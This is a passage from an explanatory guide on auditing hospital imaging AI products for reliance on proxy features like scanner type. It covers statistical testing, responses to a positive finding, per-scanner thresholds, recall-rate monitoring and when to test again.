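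1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

even if the product relies on none of the 20 features. One remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of tests and require a p-value below 0.0025. This keeps the overall chance of a false alarm just under 5%, but each test then needs about 1.9 times as many cases for the same chance of finding a real effect.

Liu and colleagues use comparisons between subgroups to find possible problems, which the auditor should then confirm in a large enough sample. If the hospital tests all 20 suspect features at the 5% level and repeats only the positive tests on new cases, a harmless feature has a 0.25% chance of testing positive twice. Over 20 features, the chance of a false alarm is again about 5%, and the hospital has to collect new cases for only a few of them. But a real effect with an 80% chance of detection in each round has only a 64% chance of being detected in both. The auditor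 should therefore also follow up large differences that narrowly miss significance in the first round.

### Responding to a positive finding

A hospital that finds a reliance on a proxy has several options:

| Response | Who can do it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse or withdraw the product | Hospital | Patients lose any benefit the product brought |
| Exclude some inputs | Hospital | The excluded patients receive different care |
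| Change how staff record the input | Hospital | The problem returns if the feature reappears |
| Set a threshold for each scanner | Usually the vendor | The model still relies on the scanner |
| Retrain the model | Vendor | The new version needs its own audit |
| Keep using it and monitor | Hospital | Errors continue until an alarm stops them |

If the product does no better than chance without the proxy, the hospital should refuse it. If the product is already in use, Liu and colleagues advise weighing the harm of stopping suddenly against that of continuing, since staff may have arranged their work around it.

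Excluding inputs works only if staff or software can recognise them before the product reads them. The image header lists the scanner's model, so a hospital can keep images from one machine away from the product. Liu and colleagues warn that exclusion can create a two-tier service. If a hospital excludes portable X-rays, for example, its sickest patients no longer benefit from the software. Changing how images are recorded avoids this problem. A clinic can photograph moles before marking them, and a radiology department can standardise the position of side markers or remove them.

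Setting a separate threshold for each scanner can correct the model's decisions without reducing its reliance on the scanner. Suppose a product adds 0.15 to every score from scanner B, and the threshold is 0.50 on scanner A. If the vendor sets the threshold for B at 0.65, every patient gets the same decision on either scanner, and the recall rate on B returns to normal. But the same patient still scores 0.15 higher on B.

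The correction fails when that shift changes. If an upgrade makes B's images look like A's, the extra 0.15 disappears while the threshold stays at 0.65. A woman with cancer who scores 0.60 would then be positive on A but negative on B. The recall rate on B also falls, which staff may mistake for an improvement.

Matching recall rates between scanners can also fail from the start if the shift in scores differs between healthy and diseased patients. Suppose scanner B adds 0.20 to the scores of healthy women but only 0.05 to those of women with cancer. More than 99% of the women screened are healthy, so matching the recall rates puts the threshold for B near 0.70. A woman with cancer who would score 0.60 on scanner A and be recalled would score 0.65 on B and not be recalled. Because the recall rates are equal, the unit may need tens of thousands of screens to notice the missed cancers. The vendor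 should therefore set the threshold using enough cancers from each scanner, as it did in Aberdeen, rather than recall rates alone. If disease is more common among one machine's patients than the other's, the rates of positive calls should not be matched anyway.

Retraining is the only response in the table that can remove the model's reliance on a proxy feature. Liu and colleagues suggest adding more varied cases, giving some cases more weight or rebalancing the data. A hospital that offers its own cases for retraining should keep others back for testing, because a model may do unusually well on cases it trained on. The hospital may also supply cases unintentionally. DeepHealth's licence lets the company train models on de-identified data derived from customers' use, and Lunit's lets the company use such data to improve its software. Unless the contract exempts audit cases, the next version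 may have trained on the hospital's test set.

Monitoring alone is reasonable if the measured effect is small and the upper end of its interval is still acceptable. Liu and colleagues recommend a *hard stop*, a minimum level of performance agreed in advance, below which the hospital immediately stops using the product. For earlier warnings, a hospital can watch the recall rate. Suppose each machine screens 250 women a week and the product normally recalls 5%, or 12 to 13 women. An alarm set at 23 recalls would go off by chance in about 0.4% of weeks. If the true rate jumped to 15%, the unit would expect 37 or 38 recalls, so the alarm would almost certainly go off in the first week. With ten machines, the unit should expect about two false alarms a year.

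Whichever response it chooses, the hospital should tell the vendor. Liu and colleagues also want hospitals to report errors to regulators, including those that staff caught in time, because another hospital may not have the same safeguards.

### When to test again

An audit applies to one version of the product, used on particular equipment and patients. A change in any of these calls for a new test, but rarely for a full audit:

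| Event | Test to repeat |
|---|---|
| New version of the AI product | Run the stored cases through both versions and repeat the main paired tests |
| Change in scanner software, image processing or dose | Compare scores and positive calls before and after; reprocess raw images if available |
| New scanner, detector, anti-scatter grid or compression paddle | Compare scores with those from the existing equipment |
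| New clinical routine, such as earlier blood tests | Compare results by date and edit the affected entries in test records |
| New site or patient group | Run the product silently and match patients |
| New use of the output, such as replacing a human reader | Start again with the list of suspects |
| Unexplained change in scores or positive calls | Check the logs and image headers, then test the likeliest cause |

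A hospital should also repeat its main tests at fixed intervals, for example once a year, because some changes happen gradually and have no specific date that would prompt a test. Mackenzie and colleagues mention detector ageing as one such change that could affect AI results.

The people who run the AI product may not hear about changes to the scanners. Mackenzie and colleagues report that some manufacturers adjust image processing on site and that screening units can usually choose among up to six image styles. A simple program can read the software version and processing settings from each image header and alert the audit team when a new value appears.

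Someone also has to act on the alert. Mackenzie and colleagues divide the responsibility among AI suppliers, equipment manufacturers, screening units and medical physicists. According to Liu and colleagues, the Royal Australian and New Zealand College of Radiologists recommends that each imaging department appoint a suitably trained radiologist to carry out regular audits. The physicists and engineers need to tell that radiologist about equipment changes in advance, because the hospital may have to save raw images before an upgrade begins.
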